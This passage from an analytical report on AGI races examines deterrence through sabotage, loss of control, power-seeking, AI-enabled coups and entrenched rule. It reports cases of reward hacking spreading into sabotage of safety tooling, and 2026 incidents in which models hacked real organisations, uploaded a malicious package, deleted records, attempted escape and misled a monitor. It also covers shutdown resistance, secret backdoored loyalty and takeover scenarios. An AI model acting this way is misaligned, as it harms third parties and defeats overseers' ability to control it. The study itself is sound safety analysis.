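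Fearon anticipates this objection from Rendall and colleagues. He argues that if we can assume any capability that physics allows, we can invent endless threats, and no policy could protect against them all. He adds that racing for such godlike powers would make little sense, because no safeguard could make them safe even in the hands of one's own government. The objection does weaken his unqualified conclusion that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution. But it is no reason to expect any particular breakthrough, and a government planning a first strike needs more than the thought that something unimaginable might work.

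Time seems to be the weaker point in Fearon's case. Submarines in lakes and bombs on the seabed take years to prepare, and he concedes that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. A rival that understood the danger only in the last few months would have to rely largely on the forces it already had. But states sometimes start early. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences that could not have stopped a full Russian attack.

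### The spy-or-attack dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that any state that races risks either theft or attack. If rivals can spy on its project, they can use what they learn to keep pace, and the lead never becomes decisive. If they can't, they have reason to attack, because they can't match the project and, on the racers' own assumption, it will leave them defenceless. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, they would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, since a system that others could still deter afterwards would not have brought a decisive advantage.

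The two authors consider three reasons a rival might not attack the leader and find that none helps the racer. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, and the leader doesn't need to race against it. The leader might try to keep its progress secret, but it would have to hide its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that neither side can spare any time for safety.

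The dilemma is not strict, because spying can partly succeed. A rival might steal enough to stay six months behind but never catch up, and might hope that this was close enough. A rival with a reason to attack also might not do so. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players may be more willing to fight because they don't face the losses of a real war.

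Whether a rival attacks also depends on what it believes about its own nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the leader can't win dominance and the rival has no need to attack. But a rival that doesn't know this could start a war over a threat that was never real. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to launch an attack in a crisis.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

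AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, base a theory of deterrence on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state does not bid for dominance through AI because it expects rivals to sabotage the bid before it succeeds, much as nuclear states do not attack each other because they expect retaliation. They argue that this is already the default situation and that governments should try to make it more stable.

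The sabotage could take many forms. Delaney arranges them by severity, from cyberattacks on data centres through covert damage to cables and power lines, assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks China much less likely to use the measures at the severe end. Delaney had co-written a critique of the theory in April 2025, and he later reduced it to three premises, with the United States as leader and China as saboteur:

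1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

so Delaney puts the chance that the theory comes true at about 25%. The numbers are personal judgements, but they have a consequence that he doesn't draw. The first two premises alone have a joint probability of 42%, and they already include a delay of six months. That is nearly the whole of the average American lead since 2023. If China kept working in the meantime, the leader could lose most of its advantage even if it refused to back down. In the 17% of cases where it does refuse, China has damaged American AI and the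 United States is racing on, which is about as dangerous a position as two nuclear powers could get into.

MAIM only works if rivals can see what the leader is doing. This may be possible, because data centres are large and need a lot of power, and Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely. An intelligence explosion that took months or years would also give rivals some time to react. But in another chapter of the RAND collection, Miles Brundage points out that the same chips have many uses and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Better algorithms are even harder to detect. Rivals also have to predict what the technology will do, which is harder than tracking it. Delaney mentions that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They might therefore see what American projects are doing without recognising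 its importance.

It is also unclear when a rival should act. A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually, and the leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney argues that a threat can deter without a precise line. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is probably more careful as a result. A saboteur could also start with small cyberattacks and let the other side infer where the limit lies. This argument seems right for deterring a reckless sprint, but it is less reassuring about slow progress, because each small step looks harmless and the attacker would have to strike first.

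The sabotage might also fail, because the leader could move its training into hardened underground sites or spread it over many places. But these changes would take time and money, and might let the rival catch up without another attack. Karl Mueller, who writes about preventive attack in the same collection, notes that the defender has a great deal to protect, while the attacker can choose whatever remains weak. Some attacks are also so cheap that they would be worth trying even with a small chance of success. Delaney adds that China might insert hidden faults into American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be afraid to use them for military purposes.

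It is also unclear whether a nuclear state would risk war over data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless, especially while most policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

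A missile strike on American soil therefore seems improbable unless the danger has become obvious to everyone, and by then it may be too late to strike. Covert sabotage is more plausible. Mueller thinks attacks below some level must carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, and the victim of a covert cyberattack may not know who was responsible. He and two colleagues have also noted that a state that is losing the race might gladly accept retaliation against its own AI, since it would lose less than its rival.

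China may not want to attack. In Mueller's account, its leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and rely on putting them to better use. The short lags of 2026 make this plan sensible, and sabotage would undermine it by slowing the project China was learning from. If American companies became much better at keeping their secrets, the plan would stop working and attack would become more attractive.

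Mueller notes that a state that had already developed AGI might itself attack its competitors' projects to preserve its advantage. Preventive attacks could therefore lengthen a lead as well as end one, if the leader was willing to strike a nuclear power whose AI was only a few months behind.

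## Why might the system stop serving the developer that built it?

A developer could keep every rival out and still lose its power, because that power depends on an AI continuing to do what the developer wants. The AI might have goals the developer never intended. Or it might follow every order while taking over so many decisions that the developer no longer has real control over them.

### Goals that nobody chose

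Engineers do not write an AI's goals into it. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they let the system attempt a task many times, score each attempt and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score depends on the system's behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Rendall and colleagues conclude that trainers mostly don't know why a system does what they reward, and that it might act very differently outside training.

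*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent trained to play a simple game. Its trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Running right therefore earned the same reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run right. The trainers could have discovered this by moving the coin, but not from the agent's scores. For a superintelligence, the equivalent test might be giving it real power for the first time, which nobody can do safely.

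A system may also learn to get high scores by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. According to the company's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research at the exact point when it learned to cheat. When asked to help write code for the safety study, the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage*. Standard safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

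When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Perhaps, without that permission, the model had been learning from a few narrow examples to break rules in general. The hints made cheating more likely than usual, so the experiment shows that bad behaviour can spread this way but provides little evidence of how often it does.

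### Why many goals lead to power

Suppose training leaves an AI with the goal of proving as many theorems as possible. More computers would help it prove more, and it would prove none if someone switched it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and avoid shutdown, although it values neither for its own sake. Money, influence and extra copies of itself would help too, and they would help just as much if the goal were to cure diseases or make paperclips. Rendall and colleagues compare this to neorealism, the international relations theory that states seek power whatever else they want. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

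The economist Joshua Gans formally modeled the conflict between an AI and its owner in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones. An owner who switches on the AI loses everything if, among other conditions, the AI is stronger than the owner and wants more than the owner and everyone weaker have combined. An off-switch may not protect the owner, because an AI built to make paperclips can't make any while it is off, so it has a reason to get rid of the switch.

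An exception is a model Gans discusses, in which the AI leaves the switch alone because it shares its owner's interests and the owner sometimes knows better. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI is considering a plan with a 60% chance of leaving the owner better off by 10 and a 40% chance of leaving the owner worse off by 20. Only the owner can tell which will happen.

AI goes ahead regardless: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

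AI lets the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

An AI that cares only about its owner's interests does better by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. But an AI gains nothing from the owner's judgement if it has other goals or always knows at least as much as the owner, and a superintelligence might fit either description. If the owner sometimes pressed the off switch by mistake, even a well-meaning superintelligence would have a reason to disable the switch.

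Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence, because it could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it on, or hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also quote Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggested that it could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A race would make that offer more tempting, since a government that expects to lose everything to the leader has little reason to refuse.

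### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that warns about the risks of advanced AI, thinks no developer could control a superintelligence built by current methods. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful control by five requirements, which in plain words are roughly these:

- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand what the system is doing.
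- **Goal modification:** they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can set limits that it keeps to.
- **Decision override:** they can reverse its individual decisions.
- **Emergency shutdown:** they can switch it off.

A developer that could only switch its system off might prevent a disaster, but it could not steer the system towards the dominance it wanted.

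Aguirre argues that these requirements are out of reach, partly because control is adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and Aguirre expects them to lose, no matter what restrictions they start with. Aguirre also argues that companies build AI under conditions that work against strong safeguards: competition, the economic pressure to delegate and the possibility that systems will spread on their own.

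The remaining argument applies even if the system is perfectly aligned. Aguirre compares the system's developer to a human chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of a fast-growing company.

| The chief executive | Time for the chief executive | Time for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Attends a meeting | 1 hour | 50 hours |
| Sleeps | 8 hours | about 17 days |
| Gets through a day | 24 hours | 50 days |
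| Takes a holiday | 1 week | 350 days |

Suppose the company has 1,000 employees and each of them needs one decision from the chief executive every company day. Because 50 company days pass in each of the chief executive's own days, that makes 50,000 decisions a day, or about 0.6 seconds per decision over eight hours. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how the company then develops well-meaning ways to bypass its boss so that it can run in real time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

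*Control Inversion* argues persuasively that a developer could not check every decision, but few chief executives try to do that. They hire managers who work at the company's speed, and they judge the company by its results. An AI developer could similarly use some systems to watch others, but this only works if the watchers are reliable. An obedient system could also wait 50 days for an answer whenever its developer insisted, though a developer in a race might not accept the delay. The speed difference therefore makes an aligned system harder to control, but *Control Inversion* makes the stronger claim that such control is "either impossible or meaningless".

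Aguirre allows that developers might keep control if they used formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and expanded its capabilities gradually and with extreme care. This would require them to reverse nearly all their current priorities. Otherwise, according to *Control Inversion*, superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it, and the first developer would not control the system "for long if at all". *Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but a few months earlier Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) had called for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence altogether.

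### Losing a superweapon

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions. They ask what must be true of a system that can defeat the world's major militaries, and argue that losing control of it would be both unusually harmful and unusually likely. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general.

A state that lost control of an AI stronger than every military would, almost by definition, have nothing that could stop it from doing harm, whereas an army can usually destroy a tank it has lost control of. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need someone to launch them, a superintelligence could plan and carry out a campaign by itself, and its military value would depend partly on this.

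The claim about how likely the developer is to lose control depends on the speed of AI progress. To bring a decisive advantage, the AI must outclass today's armies, other frontier systems, and any plausible coalition against it. Katzke and Futerman argue that slow progress would rarely achieve this, because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread to them. Dominance therefore probably requires extremely fast progress. But methods that control one system may fail on another that is orders of magnitude more capable, and fast progress leaves very little time to invent new ones.

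Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this kind of problem as a gap:

control gap = capability of AI − capacity of people and institutions to control it

In the earlier example of a fourfold speed-up, a developer's systems advance by 24 months' worth of progress in six months. If work on control goes only twice as fast, it advances by 12 months' worth, and the gap widens by 12 months. If AI speeds up both kinds of work fourfold, the gap stays the same. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that there is no agreed measure of either kind of progress, and that a widening gap is not necessarily dangerous if safeguards started with a large margin.

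The likelihood claim thus depends on whether AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. It may not. A computer can often check whether a new system is faster or scores higher, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed safety method would work on a system nobody has built yet. A developer that used AI for safety research would also have to trust the kind of system it was trying to control.

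### A sudden break or a slow surrender

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a leading American company finds evidence that its best AI is working against it, but carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. The successor behaves impeccably, so the company and the government come to trust it and give it more and more freedom to act. Once it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

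The people in the story lose control when the successor takes over, years before the break. The break looks sudden to them because the company seems to have won the race until almost the end. If they had noticed the loss of control in time, the result might have been a standoff. Rendall and colleagues warn that people might fear an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

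*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without a plot or rebellion. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people lose much of their influence over the institutions that govern them, even though each step may look sensible to those who take it.

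Competition would encourage those steps. The AI researcher John Schulman argues in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that companies run by AI might operate much faster than companies run by people, and that the same might be true of militaries and governments. In a comment thread on the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader expected that a human would always have final responsibility. Another replied that a human who can't understand what the AI is doing must either trust it blindly or give up the benefit.

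The system could stop serving its developer without ever refusing an order. The developer's board would still approve every strategy, but AI would have written the strategy, the forecasts behind it and the summary that the board read. The off-switch might still work, but a developer whose economy ran almost entirely on AI could hardly use it without severe economic damage.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to an AI may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They lose power permanently only when they have no realistic way of taking it back. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to prevent this by keeping AI under direct human control and giving it duties like those of a professional adviser: to be loyal, to be open about its actions and to get informed consent for important decisions. AI forecasts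 would help people see where those decisions might lead. These measures would help a developer whose AI was honest, but a developer with a dishonest AI would be basing its consent on that AI's own explanations.

### Tests that went wrong in 2026

No one has observed a superintelligence, but in 2026 current systems repeatedly did things their developers did not want. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth case and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as severe. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examined the first three cases in depth.

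The tests were hacking exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target computer. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a contractor's configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to get an email address, so it tried to buy a number with payment credentials or any cryptocurrency it could find. Neither worked, so it switched to a free email service, opened an account at PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

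Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value, but later concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. The researchers then reran the episode from various points with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

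In one of the other two cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise, because the company shared its name with the fictional target. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. In the other, an unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that it was on the real internet, although it continued in most reruns.

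Anthropic found no single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulated settings, which may have taught the models to assume a simulation whenever they were unsure. The company had also trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, rewarding the model only if it gave up without trying to get around the obstacle. Employees found a version without this training more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now calls a mistake.

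Anthropic built simulations of similar situations to compare models. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in a hacking exercise. It also shows how often each model tried to leave its permitted environment in other programming tasks.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
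| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but they took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like a bad exception than the start of a steady improvement. Attempted escapes, however, did fall fairly steadily. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

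An AI that monitors another AI can be misled by the other's reasoning. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning afterwards flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably caught the behaviour.

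The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct in its own test in late July, which it disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious, Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project as part of an attack on the project's software. AISI believes no harm resulted.

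iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In a separate run, Mythos 5 posted its account details in public so that other agents taking the same test could use them, and later left instructions for working together. Anthropic had found no attempt at coordination in its own four cases.

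A configuration error left AISI's tasks with no apparent solution, and according to Cyber Daily the testers thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed this instruction. In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testers were still unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

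None of these models was trying to take over anything. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and the models were working without the safeguards that protect its released products. Still, the search for money, a phone number and an email account is a small example of the reasoning behind power-seeking. Nobody had trained Mythos 5 to want an email account. It tried to get one because the task seemed to require it. A far more capable system with a larger task might need much more, and we can't tell from these incidents how far it would go to get it.

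### Reasons for doubt

The same incidents give some support to the view that capable systems will remain tools. The models did harm while doing a job people had given them, in a setting people had misconfigured. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* says that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but are easy to set up for an attack. On this view, developers need better instructions and barriers.

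Optimists add that AI is easier to control than people, because researchers can repeat an experiment on a model thousands of times and apply a successful correction to every copy. Their evidence is real, but it comes from systems whose work people can still check. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* argues that methods that work on systems weaker than humans may not work on a superintelligence. For example, a trainer can mark a school essay but may be unable to tell whether a superhuman plan is good, and so may reward a bad one.

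Alignment may also improve as systems become more capable, since a more capable system should better understand what its developer wants. Anthropic's tests for biased reasoning, in which lower scores are better, give some encouragement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest average scores of the models tested, and a trial version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In April, AISI found that neither Opus 4.7 nor Anthropic's Mythos Preview spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

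By contrast, AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Together, these results suggest that whether a model behaves well depends more on how developers train it than on how capable it is. A model can also understand people's goals without sharing them. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 attacked even though it acknowledged possible harm.

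The philosophical argument about power may also prove less than it seems to. From the premise that power is useful for most goals, it does not follow that an AI would try to seize it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, assumes that an AI would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. It would also have to prefer the gamble to what it could get by cooperating. Count a successful takeover as 1 and a failed one as 0, and let v be the value to the AI of cooperating. If p is its chance of success, an attempt makes sense only when

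p > v

An AI that can achieve 90% of what it wants by cooperating should not try to seize power unless it is more than 90% sure of winning. Developers could lower the risk by making cooperation more rewarding or by giving the AI goals that it can largely satisfy with modest resources. Training might also make it unwilling to seize power whatever the odds.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses examples from evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that groups of powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than subjugation or extermination, and that people and AI might do the same. Gans's model suggests another reason an AI might not seek power. If it could gain power only by creating a stronger AI, it would face the same control problem as its owner, and might decide not to create one. In *AI 2027*, the AI solves this problem by working out how to make its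 successor loyal, which its human developers had failed to do.

These objections are strongest for AI systems about as powerful as the people around them. Developers racing to superintelligence aim to build a system that no one can match. For such a system, p could be close to 1, so even an AI that was 90% satisfied might gain by taking over. It would also have little need to compromise with people who could not resist it. The developers can still hope that training will give the system the right goals or a firm unwillingness to seize power, but if it is as powerful as they expect, they can't rely on the risk of failure to deter it.

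## Could the first developer keep its power after all?

If a developer builds a superintelligence that does what its owner wants, as optimists about control expect, the developer keeps the power it raced for. Many people find this almost as frightening as losing control. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours thinks some of the causes are fairly likely, such as AI replacing human workers and one developer pulling far ahead. Some of the conditions that would help a misaligned AI seize power would also help the people in charge of an obedient one.

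### A coup with few accomplices

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Anyone seizing power needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do these people's work, letting a small group take over a country without them.

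Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each has a 70% chance of obeying the plotters, whatever the others do. Because any unit might refuse, the chance that all ten obey is only about 3%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the units, the plotters need only two human units to obey, and the chance rises to 49%.

Ten human units: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

Two human units: 0.7² = 0.49

In practice, units watch each other when deciding whether to comply. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which draws on research into past coups, says that visible signs of control and expected support influence that decision. Eight machine units that moved first might therefore persuade the two human units to join. Copies of one AI model are also likely to make the same decision, so replacing ten human commanders with ten copies would reduce the number of chances for a refusal from ten to little more than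 one.

Plotters who help train a model for others to use could also make it secretly loyal to them but have it behave normally in every test. The government and the army might then adopt it and not discover this loyalty until the day of the coup. If AI is already doing AI research, the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, raise the possibility of a backdoor, a hidden way to control an AI's behaviour, that the AI itself doesn't know about.

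Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access to the best systems. In the earlier example, the developer that automates its research soon has a model two years ahead of its rival's, measured at the old pace of progress. If only a dozen people can use that model, they have a huge expert workforce for planning, hacking and designing weapons. Courts, journalists and most of the company's own staff have only older systems. Strict security against foreign spies makes this more dangerous, because fewer people could notice a plot.

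A few people could gain the same power without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats consolidation, in which existing leaders tighten their hold, as a separate and probably more plausible danger. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with Hadshar, describes how several trends could reinforce each other and make it easier for someone to grab power. People who lose their economic importance are less able to resist, and confusion about what is true makes it harder for them to notice what is happening.

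Plotters would also be taking a risk with the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have made its takeover much easier. The reader added that if the AI did hand the country to the plotters, this would at least suggest that alignment was working.

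### Who is "the developer"?

A company's board, its chief executive, a few of its engineers and its government could all want control of the same system, though this report has so far treated "the developer", whether a company or a state, as a single person. *New 80k problem profile*, a post that introduces 80,000 Hours' work on the subject, reports that even among people who mainly fear a deliberate power grab, some worry most about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

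Until the superintelligence is ready, the government is far stronger than the company. The company's data centres are on the government's territory, and its staff are subject to the government's laws. The government could nationalise the company, demand the model's weights or let the company continue as a contractor that follows its orders. The company would then lose its power even if no foreign rival caught up and the AI always obeyed people. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of the American effort before superintelligence arrives.

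In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed over limits on the military's use of the company's models, which raised the question of who decides how such models are used. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A government would probably push much harder for control of a system that could win wars.

A state takeover of an AI company need not lead to tyranny. *PowerBench* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines extreme concentration of power as, roughly, a few people gaining power (acquisition), others losing theirs (disempowerment), and the new arrangement becoming hard to undo (entrenchment). An elected government that takes over an AI company gains a great deal of power, but it has not entrenched itself if courts can still restrain it and voters can still remove it.

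The company might keep its power if it finished its system before the government understood what the system was. Even after nationalisation, the state would probably need the same engineers, and any secret loyalty they had built into the model would remain. Rulers have long depended on armed forces strong enough to overthrow them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a similar problem with AI, which makes the state more capable but leaves the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A president who replaced disloyal generals with AI might then have to fear the company that supplied it.

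### An American victory and American democracy

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence could end American democracy even if it stayed under control. They are replying to the many supporters of racing who say that the United States must win to protect democracy from a Chinese dictatorship armed with superintelligence. If a superintelligence could defeat any foreign military, as these supporters assume, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country and could carry out a coup far more easily. These people might work for a company, lead the project or belong to part of the national security establishment. Democracy would survive only if they were both well-meaning and competent.

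The history of nuclear weapons gives only limited reassurance that institutions could restrain a person who controls a superintelligence. American presidents have had sole authority to launch nuclear weapons for decades, and none has used it to become a dictator. A defender of racing could cite this as evidence that institutions can restrain a person who commands overwhelming force. But nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing a country. A president can't collect taxes, find dissidents or replace a striking civil service with nuclear threats, whereas an obedient superintelligence could help with all of these.

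Katzke and Futerman think a race would make the problem worse because the winner would have to work fast, in secret and without public input. They are not sure that any superintelligence could be compatible with democracy. If nothing could effectively limit its power, they write, the best possible outcome might be "enlightened despotism". They may be too pessimistic, since a legislature could set rules for a secret project before it began, though it would have trouble telling whether anyone followed them.

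### How long such rule could last

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* observes that every past totalitarian regime eventually gave way to outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in its values. Advanced AI could weaken all three. A regime that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies left. Rendall and colleagues call this a change from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

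Resistance would be harder to organise. In 1989 the East German secret police had roughly 90,000 employees and 180,000 informants, about one for every 60 inhabitants, and still could not prevent the protests that brought down the regime. AI could read every message in a country at a small fraction of the cost. Autonomous weapons might let one person command an entire army with no soldiers who could change sides.

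Dictatorships are often vulnerable when the dictator dies and possible successors fight each other. AI systems don't die, so a ruler could instruct them to preserve the regime and train their own replacements to do the same. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings among the developments that could fix the course of the future for a very long time. He thinks such mechanisms are fairly likely to emerge within our lifetimes, but says he is not very confident of this.

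A ruler who wanted to prevent any change to the regime would have to give up the power to change it too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its owner's at one moment, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match as the owner's goals change. With a dynamically aligned AI that always follows the current ruler, an heir with different ideas could still change the regime. A statically aligned AI that enforces the founder's original wishes for ever might prevent this, but a founder who had second thoughts ten years later couldn't change the regime either, because the AI would be stronger than any army.

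Small risks also add up over long periods. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about 0.07%. This risk includes alignment failure, quarrels within the ruling group, and any rival whose nuclear weapons still work. But a regime might start with a high risk and lower it steadily as its AI improved, so its early years would probably be the best time to stop it.

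*Stable totalitarianism* considers permanent rule possible but not particularly likely, since a regime would have to solve serious technical problems while its own citizens and the rest of the world resisted. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the usual ways of correcting an abuse would fail. The arguments about surveillance and automated armies are explanations of this kind, but they assume systems far more reliable than any available in 2026.

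### Why an obedient AI suits a tyrant

Many methods that make an AI obey its owner would help any owner, including a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the resulting dilemma in detail. A misaligned AGI might take over, but an aligned one might help someone else take over. They take the second part of this dilemma from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued that a fully aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is".

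Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the group of people whose goals an AI shares its alignment target. If the target is a company's board, the AI gives no weight to anyone else, and the board can use it against them. If the target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it to exploit. An aligned AGI therefore need not be dangerous in principle, but in practice a few people choose the target and can usually change it later. The table shows how Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assess several methods.

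| Method | How it could prevent a takeover by AI | How it could help a tyrant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human or AI feedback | Rewards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | Designers can reward whatever behaviour they like, and a little extra training can undo the original lessons |
| Representation engineering (changing a model's internal activity) | Can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power | The same technique can make it less honest |
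| Corrigibility (making an AI accept correction) | Lets people repair bad goals | Lets whoever is in charge insert bad ones |
| Robustness (keeping behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations) | Helps good goals survive outside training | Gives little direct help, and makes the model harder to trick |

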